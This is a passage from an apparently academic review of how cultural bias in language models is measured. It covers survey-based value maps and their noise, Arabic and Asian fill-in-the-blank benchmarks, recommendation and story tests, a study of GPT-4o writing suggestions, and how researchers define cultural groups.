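A model's place on the map is useful only if it stays roughly the same when someone asks the questions again. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers. They gave each model the same ten questions with 30 different introductions, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent in each of three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the "friendly" one warm and the "combative" one blunt. They also repeated one introduction ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. For each model and question they calculated

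noise-to-signal ratio = (σ<sub>seed</sub> + σ<sub>prompt</sub>) / σ<sub>culture</sub>

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. σ<sub>seed</sub> is the spread of the model's answers to the repeated prompt, σ<sub>prompt</sub> is their spread across the 30 introductions, and σ<sub>culture</sub> is the spread of the 12 models' average answers to that question. A value above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

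Of the 120 combinations of model and question, 117 had enough answers to calculate a ratio. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of these (42%) and reached 5.56 in the worst case. The table shows a selection of models, with positions for the standard tone. Higher numbers mean more self-expression and more secular values.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Median ratio | Questions above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
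| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

The name σ<sub>culture</sub> is misleading, because the quantity measures how much models differ from one another and uses no human answers. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.3 between repeats and by 0.6 between introductions. If the models' averages have a spread of 1.8, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.6) / 1.8, or 0.5. If the models agree more closely and the spread is only 0.6, the ratio rises to 1.5, although this model is as consistent as before.

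A high ratio can therefore mean that a model is erratic or that all the models give similar answers. For example, if every model answered between 8 and 10 on whether homosexuality is justifiable, the ratio could exceed 1 for each model even though they all clearly differed from a country whose average was 2. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding questions with a ratio above 1 from claims about a model's culture. This is sensible for telling models apart, but it could remove the questions on which models most clearly share a view. Researchers would need to compare the noise with the spread between countries to find out whether a model differs from a population.

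GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest median ratios, yet they were about seven map units apart, further than GPT-4o was from any country in the earlier study. At least one of them must be a poor stand-in for humanity's average, however consistent it is. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore call the ratio a check on reliability (whether the answers are consistent), not validity (whether they measure values at all). The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too low because its provider offers no setting for repeating the random choices, and the researchers recorded that source of noise as zero.

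Two models had no position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion whichever introduction was used, and AceGPT-7B, a model its developers adapted for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. These questions distinguish countries well, and developers often train models to avoid such subjects. Rewording a question can hide the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around refusals by AceGPT-7B, and this was the least reliable question in the set, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's own wording, "How important is God", the median fell to 0.95.

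### Why the shared skew remains

Despite this noise, all ten models with a position fell on the self-expression side of the map, at values from 0.88 to 6.05. Their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Nguyen and Ahmad give for the earlier study. Errors in different directions partly cancel in an average, so the group's tendency can be clear even when individual models' positions are uncertain.

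Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, the largest shift, and Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. GPT-4o's three nearest countries in Tao and colleagues' study were all within half a unit, so a shift as large as Mistral-7B's would change which country a model seems to resemble. But GPT-4o was about four units from Jordan, Libya and Ghana, farther than any change of tone moved a model. On average, the friendly and combative tones also moved models further towards self-expression and secular values, away from those countries. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these models answer more like Finns than like Jordanians, but it is too weak to distinguish between similar countries such as Finland and the Netherlands.

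The ten models skewed clearly only on the self-expression axis. On the traditional–secular axis, they ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, and some were more traditional than secular. The five models that Tao and colleagues tested followed the same pattern. "Self-expressive" therefore describes what the models share more accurately than "Western", which is too broad.

The method probably produces an error that all the models share, which averaging can't remove. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two others always answered 10, the highest possible score, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. A country can average 10 only if every respondent chooses 10. Comparing a model's most common answer with a national average therefore exaggerates how extreme the model is, which may explain some of the more remote positions in the table. It doesn't explain why so many models' answers were at the liberal end of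 the scale.

Some survey questions also make little sense for a model. People can answer from experience when asked how happy they are or whether they have ever signed a petition. A model has to imitate a respondent or guess. Its answer may reflect the text it was trained on, but researchers can't interpret it as they would a person's.

### The order of options and the language of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested changes to survey prompts that should matter even less than tone. They gave five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from a collection of international surveys. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", and asked for either the number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's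 average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data.

The comparison is striking partly because national averages differ so little. One step on a four-option question is 0.33 on the same scale, nearly three times the spread between countries. Human answers also depend on the order of options. Khan and colleagues didn't give the altered questions to people, so their experiment can't show how much more sensitive models are than people. It does show that researchers need to try other formats before treating small differences between a model and a country as cultural.

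The researchers also examined the preferences models show in their choices. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, for instance with a more individualist or collectivist tone, and the models rated the rewritten letters. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, their preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. The shift was 0.49 for letters with an indulgent or a restrained tone, but only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy.

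Khan and colleagues got less encouraging results from cultural prompting than Tao and colleagues. They asked the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. After software had optimized the prompts using examples of human answers, the ratio was still 1.94. On this measure, a country's views were on average closer to those of a randomly chosen foreign country than to the answers of a model imitating it. The ratio may again be large partly because the study compared a model's single answers with national figures, which lie closer together. Both teams could be right, since cultural prompting can bring a model's answers closer to those of most countries and still leave them far away.

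In another experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim that GPT-4o values the lives of Pakistanis above those of Chinese people, and both above those of Americans. They had GPT-4o choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another. It showed clear preferences when it had to pick one. When they added a "no preference" option, which the original researchers had left out, it chose that option every time. The ranking of countries therefore depended on whether that option was offered. This does not prove that the model has no such leaning, because post-training could have taught it to declare all lives equal.

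Most of these studies used English, which could make a model answer more like an English speaker. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in the interview *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that his team had since repeated its analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged. The interview gives no figures, and Spanish is also the language of Spain. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with surveys in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, but the first three are European in origin and spoken mainly in rich countries, and Portuguese is shared by Portugal and Brazil.

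A stronger test would compare several countries that share a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) makes this comparison for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic and for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish. It covers four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model gave the same answers for all three Arabic-speaking countries, it would be responding to the language rather than the country.

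A model's answers may also depend on where its developer is based. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot and found that the two expressed distinct cultural perspectives. But the Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested all fell on the self-expression side. These findings are compatible, since a Chinese model's answers can differ from an American model's and still be further from Chinese survey answers than a Chinese person's would be.

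### Do less WEIRD models respect human rights less?

Zhou and colleagues report that less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that violated human rights. They warn that correcting any bias toward WEIRD values by making models more varied could lead to more of these answers.

The researchers had five models choose answers to questions from the World Values Survey. Three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the majority decided. They repeated the judging with regional charters from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa. In the table, a model's WEIRDness is the average of its five rank correlations with the WEIRD traits, and the other columns give the percentage of its answers judged to violate each document.

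| Model | WEIRDness | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The 2% to 4% difference is in percentage points and holds only in comparison with GPT-4. Qwen's rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model. The three most WEIRD models differed from one another by up to 2.8 points, so something other than WEIRDness also affects the rate. GPT-4 may have had more thorough post-training. The pattern is even weaker under the regional documents. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had the second-lowest rate under both the Arab and the African charters, and GPT-3.5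 had the highest rate under the South-East Asian one.

The differences are also small compared with the judging models' errors. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with help from an expert on the declaration, and found that the judging models were right 91% of the time. A 9% error rate could easily hide or create a difference of two to four points, especially if the judges made more mistakes about some models than others. Three of the five models also judged their own answers.

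A more basic problem is that the judges could count a report of a rights violation as a violation itself. Some of the answers do endorse discrimination. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. But the survey also asks how often opposition candidates "are prevented from running" in the respondent's country. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. In a country where the government does bar its opponents, that answer is true, and a person who gives it may be complaining about the practice. A model would have scored better there by falsely answering "not at all often".

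The same confusion affects the WEIRD side of the comparison. GPT-3.5 expressed "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, as did 60% of Germans but only 31% of Libyans. Germans and Libyans were rating different police forces, so the German answer doesn't show more respect for rights. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many of the survey's questions have little to do with human rights and propose a shorter set for future tests.

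A model can describe a moral view without endorsing it. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. If a sociologist asks a model about opinion in Tajikistan, it should report the 23%. If a husband there asks whether he may hit his wife, the model can still say no, and the survey gives it no reason to answer differently. Zhou and colleagues' prompt ended with "my answer would be" and named no country, so their results can't show whether a model was predicting a likely respondent's choice or expressing a view it would repeat to a user.

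Researchers can separately test how well a model describes a population by asking it to estimate how that population answered a survey. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), models estimate the distribution of answers for a given country and survey round, and the researchers plot these estimates on the Inglehart–Welzel map beside the real results. The models were better at locating countries on the map than at tracking how their values had changed.

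## Tests of what models write and suggest

Researchers also test models' ordinary outputs, because people mostly use chatbots to draft emails, suggest names or tell stories, and a survey can't show whether a model that answers questions like a Finn also writes like one. These tests don't ask a model about experiences it cannot have, and most don't make it choose a number on a scale. But researchers have to decide for themselves which words count as Western, whereas survey data include the country each human answer came from.

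### Filling a gap in an Arabic sentence

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called CAMeL, whose final version appeared in 2024. It contains 20,368 items in Arabic, each associated with either Arab or Western culture: people's names, foods, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. The total overstates the test's breadth, because 11,436 of the items are Western cities and only 142 are drinks. Many items came from Wikidata, a public database. To find more, the researchers searched web text for phrases such as "sister named" and collected the words that followed. Two native Arabic speakers then sorted the results by culture.

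The researchers also took 628 sentences from posts on Twitter (now X) and replaced the item in each with a blank. In 250 of them the wording calls for something Arab, while the other 378 would suit an item from either culture. For each sentence, they compared Western items with Arab items of the same type and calculated

bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the model gives the Western item a higher probability) / (all pairs)

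In one sentence, the writer boasts of an Arab cook's skills and ends with "today I made ___". The score is the percentage of Western-Arab pairs in which the Western dish is more probable, no matter by how much. Suppose a model gives spaghetti a probability of 0.003 and shawarma 0.002. With only these two candidates, the score is 100. If mansaf, a Jordanian lamb dish, is added at 0.004 and lasagne at 0.001, the Western dish is more probable in only one of the four pairs (spaghetti against shawarma), so the score falls to 25.

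A score of 0 means the Arab item always wins, and 50 means neither side has an overall advantage. The table gives averages for some of the models, all from 2023 or earlier.

| Model | Training text | Score, Arab context | Score, neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 46 languages | 63 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not disclosed | 62 | 61 |
| XLM-R large | Web text in many languages | 54 | 56 |
| JAIS | Arabic and English | 51 | 52 |
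| MARBERT | Arabic tweets | 49 | 50 |
| mBERT | Wikipedia in many languages | 49 | 50 |
| ARBERT | Standard Arabic | 46 | 48 |

A score near 50 means no overall preference, so only the models at the top of the table clearly prefer Western items in Arab contexts, although Naous and colleagues conclude that the models do so in general. There is better support for their finding that the context hardly mattered. The models ranked the dishes almost the same way after a sentence about Arab cooking as after a neutral one. Scores also differed widely between types of item, which the averages don't show. In Arab contexts, XLM-R large scored 39 on women's names but 84 on places of worship, where it usually gave churches a higher probability than mosques.

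The researchers also had models write stories about characters with Arab or Western names. The word "poor" appeared more often in stories about Arab characters, many of which began with the character being born into a poor and modest family. A survey about values would not have revealed this association.

### Six Arabic corpora

To look for a cause, Naous and colleagues compared six collections of Arabic text: two of local news, one of international news, a web crawl, Wikipedia and 60 million tweets. They trained a 4-gram model on each. Such a model predicts a word from the three before it by counting how often each four-word sequence occurs, so its bias score reflects what is in the text. Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by international news and the web crawl. Local news and tweets had the least Western scores. The researchers note that much of Arabic Wikipedia is about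 Western subjects, and that some Arabic web pages are probably machine translations from English.

This makes training text a plausible cause, but the language models' own scores don't clearly support it. If models learn Arab associations better from tweets than from Wikipedia, MARBERT, trained only on tweets, should score lower than mBERT, trained only on Wikipedia, but both score 49. The two models also differ in size and language coverage, so this comparison doesn't rule out the explanation.

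### The same test in nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. The researchers collected 19,530 items and 2,173 sentences, and tested four newer open-weight models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. In sentences that called for a local item, the models usually gave the Western one a higher probability in 30% to 40% of pairs. They favoured local items overall, but by much less than the researchers think they should. The share of pairs in which the Western item was more probable was only slightly higher in neutral sentences, as in Arabic.

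When the researchers translated the sentences and items into English, the scores rose to between 40% and 70%. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Results again varied by type of item, from about 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese.

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, identify a flaw in these scores. A word's probability depends on how common it is as well as on the sentence, so spaghetti could beat shawarma merely because it occurs more often in the training text. They correct for this by subtracting the item's log-probability when the model sees no sentence at all:

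adjusted score = log P(item after the sentence) − log P(item alone)

Suppose a model gives spaghetti a probability of 0.0015 and shawarma 0.0002 without the sentence about Arab cooking. Adding the sentence doubles spaghetti's probability to 0.003 and multiplies shawarma's by ten, to 0.002. Spaghetti is still more probable, but shawarma has the higher adjusted score because its probability rose by a larger factor.

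Lee and colleagues used this correction to test Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its bias score was 37.5 in Arabic sentences with an Arab context and 41.9 in neutral ones. The corresponding scores were 47.0 and 49.4 in Korean, and 12.8 and 19.7 in Vietnamese. All six scores are below 50, so on this measure the model leaned towards local items even in neutral sentences. This may be partly because any Vietnamese sentence, for example, makes Vietnamese names more likely than they would be with no sentence at all. Across four models and ten languages, the average score with a local context was 43 before the researchers trained the models to lower it.

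A score of 0 is not a realistic target either. One *Camellia* sentence describes a classic dish from the Chinese city of Changsha that smells bad and tastes good. The answer is stinky tofu, but the test compares randomly chosen Chinese dishes with Western ones, and a model that can identify the dish has no reason to rank other Chinese dishes above lasagne. Another sentence reports a Chinese basketball team's narrow away win and leaves out the opponent. The lists of Chinese and Western clubs contain only football clubs, so probably neither includes a correct answer.

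### Which items count as local

In *Camellia*, "Western" means the United States, Canada, Mexico and Europe. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out Australia, New Zealand and South America. They dropped clothing from the test because traditional dress is everyday wear in Pakistan but mostly for special occasions in China and Japan. They also replaced many Chinese, Japanese and Korean first names from Wikidata because the names had gone out of fashion.

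Other choices are harder to defend. The guidelines for the Indian languages required annotators to discard names associated with Arab culture, although many Indian Muslims have such names. CAMeL counts mosques as Arab and churches as Western, although millions of Arabs are Christians. The close agreement among annotators in both projects shows that they applied the same rules, but it doesn't show that the rules fit the people concerned.

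A foreign item can also be a good answer. Pizza is popular in India, so a model that completes "tonight I'm eating ___" with "pizza" in Hindi may be describing an ordinary meal there. Naous and colleagues accept that the right default for a neutral sentence depends on the user. Researchers would need to know how often local people write "pizza" in such sentences before calling the default biased, and neither benchmark measures this. Lists of items also don't measure how a text explains events, for example whether it presents people in the Middle East as actors or only as victims of outside forces. Shahid (2026) tried to measure this in *Computational Orientalism*, but relied on an AI model's scores without formally checking them against independent human judges.

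### Asking for three examples

In *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, Kumar and Mhatre (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name three examples of each of 44 kinds of thing, including people, buildings and products. GPT-5 assigned each example to a country, and the researchers scored the countries using Zhou and colleagues' WEIRD scheme. They asked every question three times and kept only the least WEIRD response, so the results don't show a model's usual answer.

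Even so, an average of 79.8% of the answers counted as WEIRD. Asking for "demographically diverse examples" lowered the figure to 57.7%, and also asking the model to think about how to avoid bias lowered it to 52.5%. A version with a legal warning lowered it only to 68.9%. The warning that race, gender and age must not influence the output may have seemed to contradict the request for diversity.

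The best prompt reduced the WEIRD share of answers about people from 92.2% to 67.8%, but the share for products fell only from 100% to 90%. The extra variety came largely from a few big countries. With the diversity prompts, the United States still appeared 323 times, compared with 104 for India and 57 for China.

The questions mentioned no place or culture, so an American answer was not wrong. American companies make many of the world's best-known products, and someone who asks in English for three examples may want famous ones. Kumar and Mhatre don't say what share of WEIRD answers would be fair. Their results show how narrow the models' defaults are and that one added sentence can widen them. They don't show how many of the American examples a user would have wanted to replace.

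### Stories from three Indian traditions

All these tests treat a culture as a set of names and objects, but *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) examined whole stories. The study asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, about a hero who protects cattle; classical Tamil Sangam poetry; and Bengali village folk tales. Some prompts only named the tradition, some added details, and some were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The 54 resulting texts were about 150 to 200 words each. The study converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with those of passages from the real traditions, translated into English. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

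For both models and all three traditions, the texts were on average closer to their own tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models didn't produce one generic Indian story. Rathore also averaged each model's texts for each tradition and found similarities of 0.52 to 0.66 between these averages, which he interprets as partial homogenisation. The evidence for this is weak because the paper doesn't report how similar the real traditions are to one another on the same measure. Averaging also removes what is particular to each text, which makes the groups look more alike.

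The stories appeared less faithful to the real tradition when the prompts were in the regional language, with similarity scores falling from 0.73 to 0.47 for Rajasthan and from 0.67 to 0.39 for Bengal. But the scoring software was trained mainly on English and compared Hindi and Bengali stories with English translations. As Rathore acknowledges, this probably exaggerates the drop. The result is therefore only weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues' finding that strong models usually answer cultural questions better in the local language.

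Human readers can judge such stories more reliably. Rathore describes a much larger study, TALES, in which 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions checked 540 model-written stories and found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of them. When asked directly about the same cultural content in English, the models answered correctly about 77% of the time. A model can evidently answer questions about a custom correctly and still misrepresent it in a story, so a good score on a cultural benchmark doesn't guarantee accurate writing.

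### Writing with and without suggestions

Users can ignore or correct a model's skewed output, so evidence of skew doesn't show that it affects them. The best evidence of an effect on users comes from an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions were up to ten words long and appeared in grey after the writer's own words, and the writer could accept them by pressing Tab.

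| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |

The Indians saved 35% of their time and the Americans 30%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because they got more "productivity" from each suggestion. The researchers calculated this by dividing a person's total writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, which lowers the score of anyone who accepts many. Suppose two people write 0.30 words a second unaided, and each suggestion adds 0.02. The one who accepts three reaches 0.36, or 0.12 per suggestion, while the one who accepts six reaches 0.42, or 0.07 per suggestion,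 even though each suggestion helped them equally. The claim that Indians gained less is therefore poorly supported.

The evidence that their writing changed is stronger. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic, again measured with embeddings, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Indians who used suggestions moved towards the way Americans wrote alone (a standardized effect of 0.22) more than Americans who used them moved towards the way Indians wrote alone (0.12). Texts also became more alike within each country, so the two groups probably converged partly because both moved towards GPT-4o's style.

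The researchers then trained a simple program to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on texts written alone to 83.5% on texts written with suggestions. On the emails, which didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. Always guessing India would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

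Some of the changes are easy to see in the texts. One Indian participant who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with GPT-4o's suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the model supplied the phrases about family gatherings, joyous celebrations, happiness and warmth. A participant writing alone about biryani explained how to make the Malabar style with nutmeg, while one writing with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it was.

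It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food, and Christmas first for a festival. No Indian who wrote alone chose sushi, but three of the 36 with suggestions did. Christmas was about equally common in both groups, chosen by three of the 24 who wrote alone and five of the 36 with suggestions. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 texts written alone and 16 of 36 written with suggestions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Indians less familiar with American culture than these Prolific workers might be influenced more, or might reject more of the suggestions.

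## How researchers define a cultural group

Culture is hard to observe directly, so researchers group people by an attribute that is easier to observe, which they call a cultural proxy. In the experiment with GPT-4o's writing suggestions, the proxy was residence, and people counted as Indian if they had always lived in India. Another team might have sorted participants by first language or religion and compared different groups.

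### Language first, then country

*CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 378 papers that offer datasets or methods for making language technology work across cultures. The main proxy for culture was language in 72.8% of cases, a country or region in 22.2%, and something else in 5%.

They also counted which groups appeared in papers that covered ten groups or fewer. Of the 235 such papers that defined groups by language, more than half included English and about a third included Chinese. These papers covered 113 languages, but only nine appeared 20 times or more. Of the 50 that defined groups by geography, about half included the United States and India, and a third included China. Of the 79 places covered, 70 appeared five times or fewer. India gets far more attention in these papers than its share of web text would suggest. English may lead partly because some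 researchers include it only for comparison.

The survey drew mainly on the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose members might be expected to define cultural groups by language. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, also searched other sources and found a more even split. Of 90 papers, 37 used region, 35 language and 17 both. The two surveys selected and coded papers differently, so the difference in their results doesn't show that researchers have moved from country to language.

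### Whose culture, and which part of it

None of the papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed explicitly defined culture. The reviewers therefore inferred from each paper's data what its authors had treated as culture, and sorted these proxies into two kinds. Demographic proxies, such as region, religion, age or class, identify the people being studied, while semantic proxies, such as food, kinship terms or etiquette, identify the part of their lives being studied. The two are chosen independently and can be combined, as in a study of festivals in one country, where the country is the demographic proxy and festivals are the semantic one.

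Separating the group a study covers from the aspect of culture it tests helps explain why some results only seem to conflict. The Arabic fill-in-the-blank test treated Arabs as one group and tested names, foods and places, while the survey studies defined groups by country and tested values. A model could know every dish in Jordan and still misjudge what Jordanians think about divorce, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

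Adilazuarda and colleagues used an existing list for the semantic side, made up of 21 areas of vocabulary that vary with culture, including time, kinship, agriculture and the house. Researchers had concentrated on a few of these, especially values. The usual demographic categories follow Western discussions of diversity, so studies commonly include race and gender but often omit caste, which matters more in much of India.

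The reviewers also use anthropology's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description is an outsider's account of what people of a certain type do, while a thick one also includes how those people explain it themselves. A multiple-choice question about a custom usually covers only the thin description.

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, define culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and that develop as they interact. They divide culture into three branches and sort 127 publications by branch.

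| Branch | Element | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideational | Concepts | Diwali, schnitzel |
| Ideational | Knowledge | Local farming methods |
| Ideational | Values | Standards of beauty |
| Ideational | Norms and morals | Obedience to parents |
| Ideational | Artifacts | Poems, films |
| Linguistic | Dialects | African American English |
| Linguistic | Styles, registers and genres | Formal speech, slang, folk tales |
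| Social | Relationships | Father and son, colleagues |
| Social | Context | A wedding, a gesture |
| Social | Communicative goals | Apologizing, persuading |
| Social | Demographics | Income, nationality |

Most of the datasets they found belong to the ideational branch. Few cover how people adjust their speech to a relationship or an occasion, partly because most define a culture by a standard language or a national border.

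Liu and colleagues list income and nationality as elements of culture, while Adilazuarda and colleagues use these demographics to identify whose culture is under study. The second approach is more practical for a dataset builder because it separates whom to recruit from what to ask them.

### Hard cases

Many researchers admit that their proxies are crude. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations that researchers reported in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. (Naitian Zhou is not the Zhou of *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*) The most common limitation, reported in 40% of papers, was that the data covered only a few cultures. About 37% described their proxy as too narrow or too coarse, and 28% specifically mentioned variation within groups. Researchers were concerned that they had collected stereotypes in 14% of papers, and that their data would not change as the culture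 did in 12%. These figures include only the limitations researchers acknowledged, so they may understate the problems. For instance, hardly any benchmark updates itself, but few researchers mention this.

Language is a poor proxy for culture when several countries share it, as the counts of web text showed. Liu and colleagues give the example of coffee with extra sugar and cream, which is called "kopi ga dai" in Singaporean English and a "double-double" in Canada. A website that offers a Spanish version seldom lets visitors choose a regional variety, so the site's owners choose the variety for them.

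Defining a cultural group by country does not work when customs differ within the country. Tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a question about how "Chinese people" eat it has no single correct answer.

Migrants and their children are hard to classify by either country or language. Zhou and colleagues retell a scene from an ethnography of Latina students at an American high school. Lupe challenges Patricia in Spanish, and Patricia answers in English that Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough to use on her. The girls belong to rival gangs, and both see speaking Spanish as a claim to being authentically Mexican. Labelling them "American" would miss what they are arguing about, and labelling them "Spanish-speaking" would take for granted what they dispute.

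Studies usually handle migrants with a simple rule or leave them out. *NLPositionality* assigned participants to the country where they had lived longest. Under that rule, a woman who moved from Mexico to the United States at 30 would count as Mexican until she was 60 and as American afterwards. The prompts in Tao and colleagues' survey experiment described a person born and living in the same country, so they did not represent migrants like her.

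Religion is a better proxy for culture than country for some purposes, because it crosses borders. Software that buys groceries for an observant Jew or Muslim has to respect dietary laws whether the customer lives in Paris or Jakarta. Religion is a poor proxy for other purposes, since a Catholic in Goa and a Catholic in Poland share a liturgy but not a language or a cuisine.

### Thirty-seven groups in one Indian state

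Goa, a small state on India's west coast, combines most of these difficulties. Portugal ruled it for about 450 years, suppressed its language, Konkani, and changed its caste hierarchy. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) builds a test of stereotypes around 37 groups that matter to Goans. Some, such as Hindus, Catholics and the elderly, exist across India. Others are local, including the Render (palm toddy tappers), Tarvottis (seafarers), Mundkars (tenants), "Gulfies" (people who have returned from the Gulf) and "Bhaile" (migrants from outside Goa). Konkani speakers themselves form several groups, depending partly on whether they write in the Devanagari or Roman script.

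Barbosa, a native Goan, chose the groups and checked them informally with other Goans. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to generate 370 stereotypes, and three Goans from different regions and religious communities judged whether each was a recognizable stereotype in Goa. The researchers kept the 316 that at least two of the three accepted and turned them into 313 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name, as in "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" and "Many Gaudas own ancestral houses", which name two Goan castes.

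They gave the pairs to five older multilingual models and counted how often each model found the stereotypical sentence more probable, with 50% again meaning no preference. The models scored between 50.2% and 62.3% in English, but only 49.2% to 53.4% in Konkani. Two of the models could barely distinguish meaningful Konkani sentences from meaningless ones, so their neutral scores reflect poor Konkani ability. IndicBERT-v2 made that distinction 91.4% of the time but still scored 49.2% on the stereotype pairs, which Barbosa and colleagues interpret as a lack of knowledge about Goa.

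In English, the two models with the best coverage of Indian languages scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower on purely Goan groups than on groups known throughout India. The researchers conclude that the models had learned Indian stereotypes instead of Goan ones. That is plausible, but the rarity of names such as "Tarvottis" could lower the scores by itself, as with the raw scores in the Arabic test.

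The case for local categories therefore depends more on the Goans who recognized them than on the model scores. A dataset that records only "Indian" and "Hindu" cannot represent tensions between tenants and landlords or between locals and returned migrants. Some categories do have national counterparts. "Bamon", for example, is the Goan term for Brahmins. Barbosa and colleagues did not compare their stereotypes with those in a national Indian dataset, so how much the two differ is unknown.

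Using smaller groups did not remove disagreement either. The three annotators' agreement score was only 0.446, where 1 is perfect agreement. Barbosa and colleagues attribute this to real differences of opinion among Goans from different regions and religions.

### Are mined cultural facts stereotypes?

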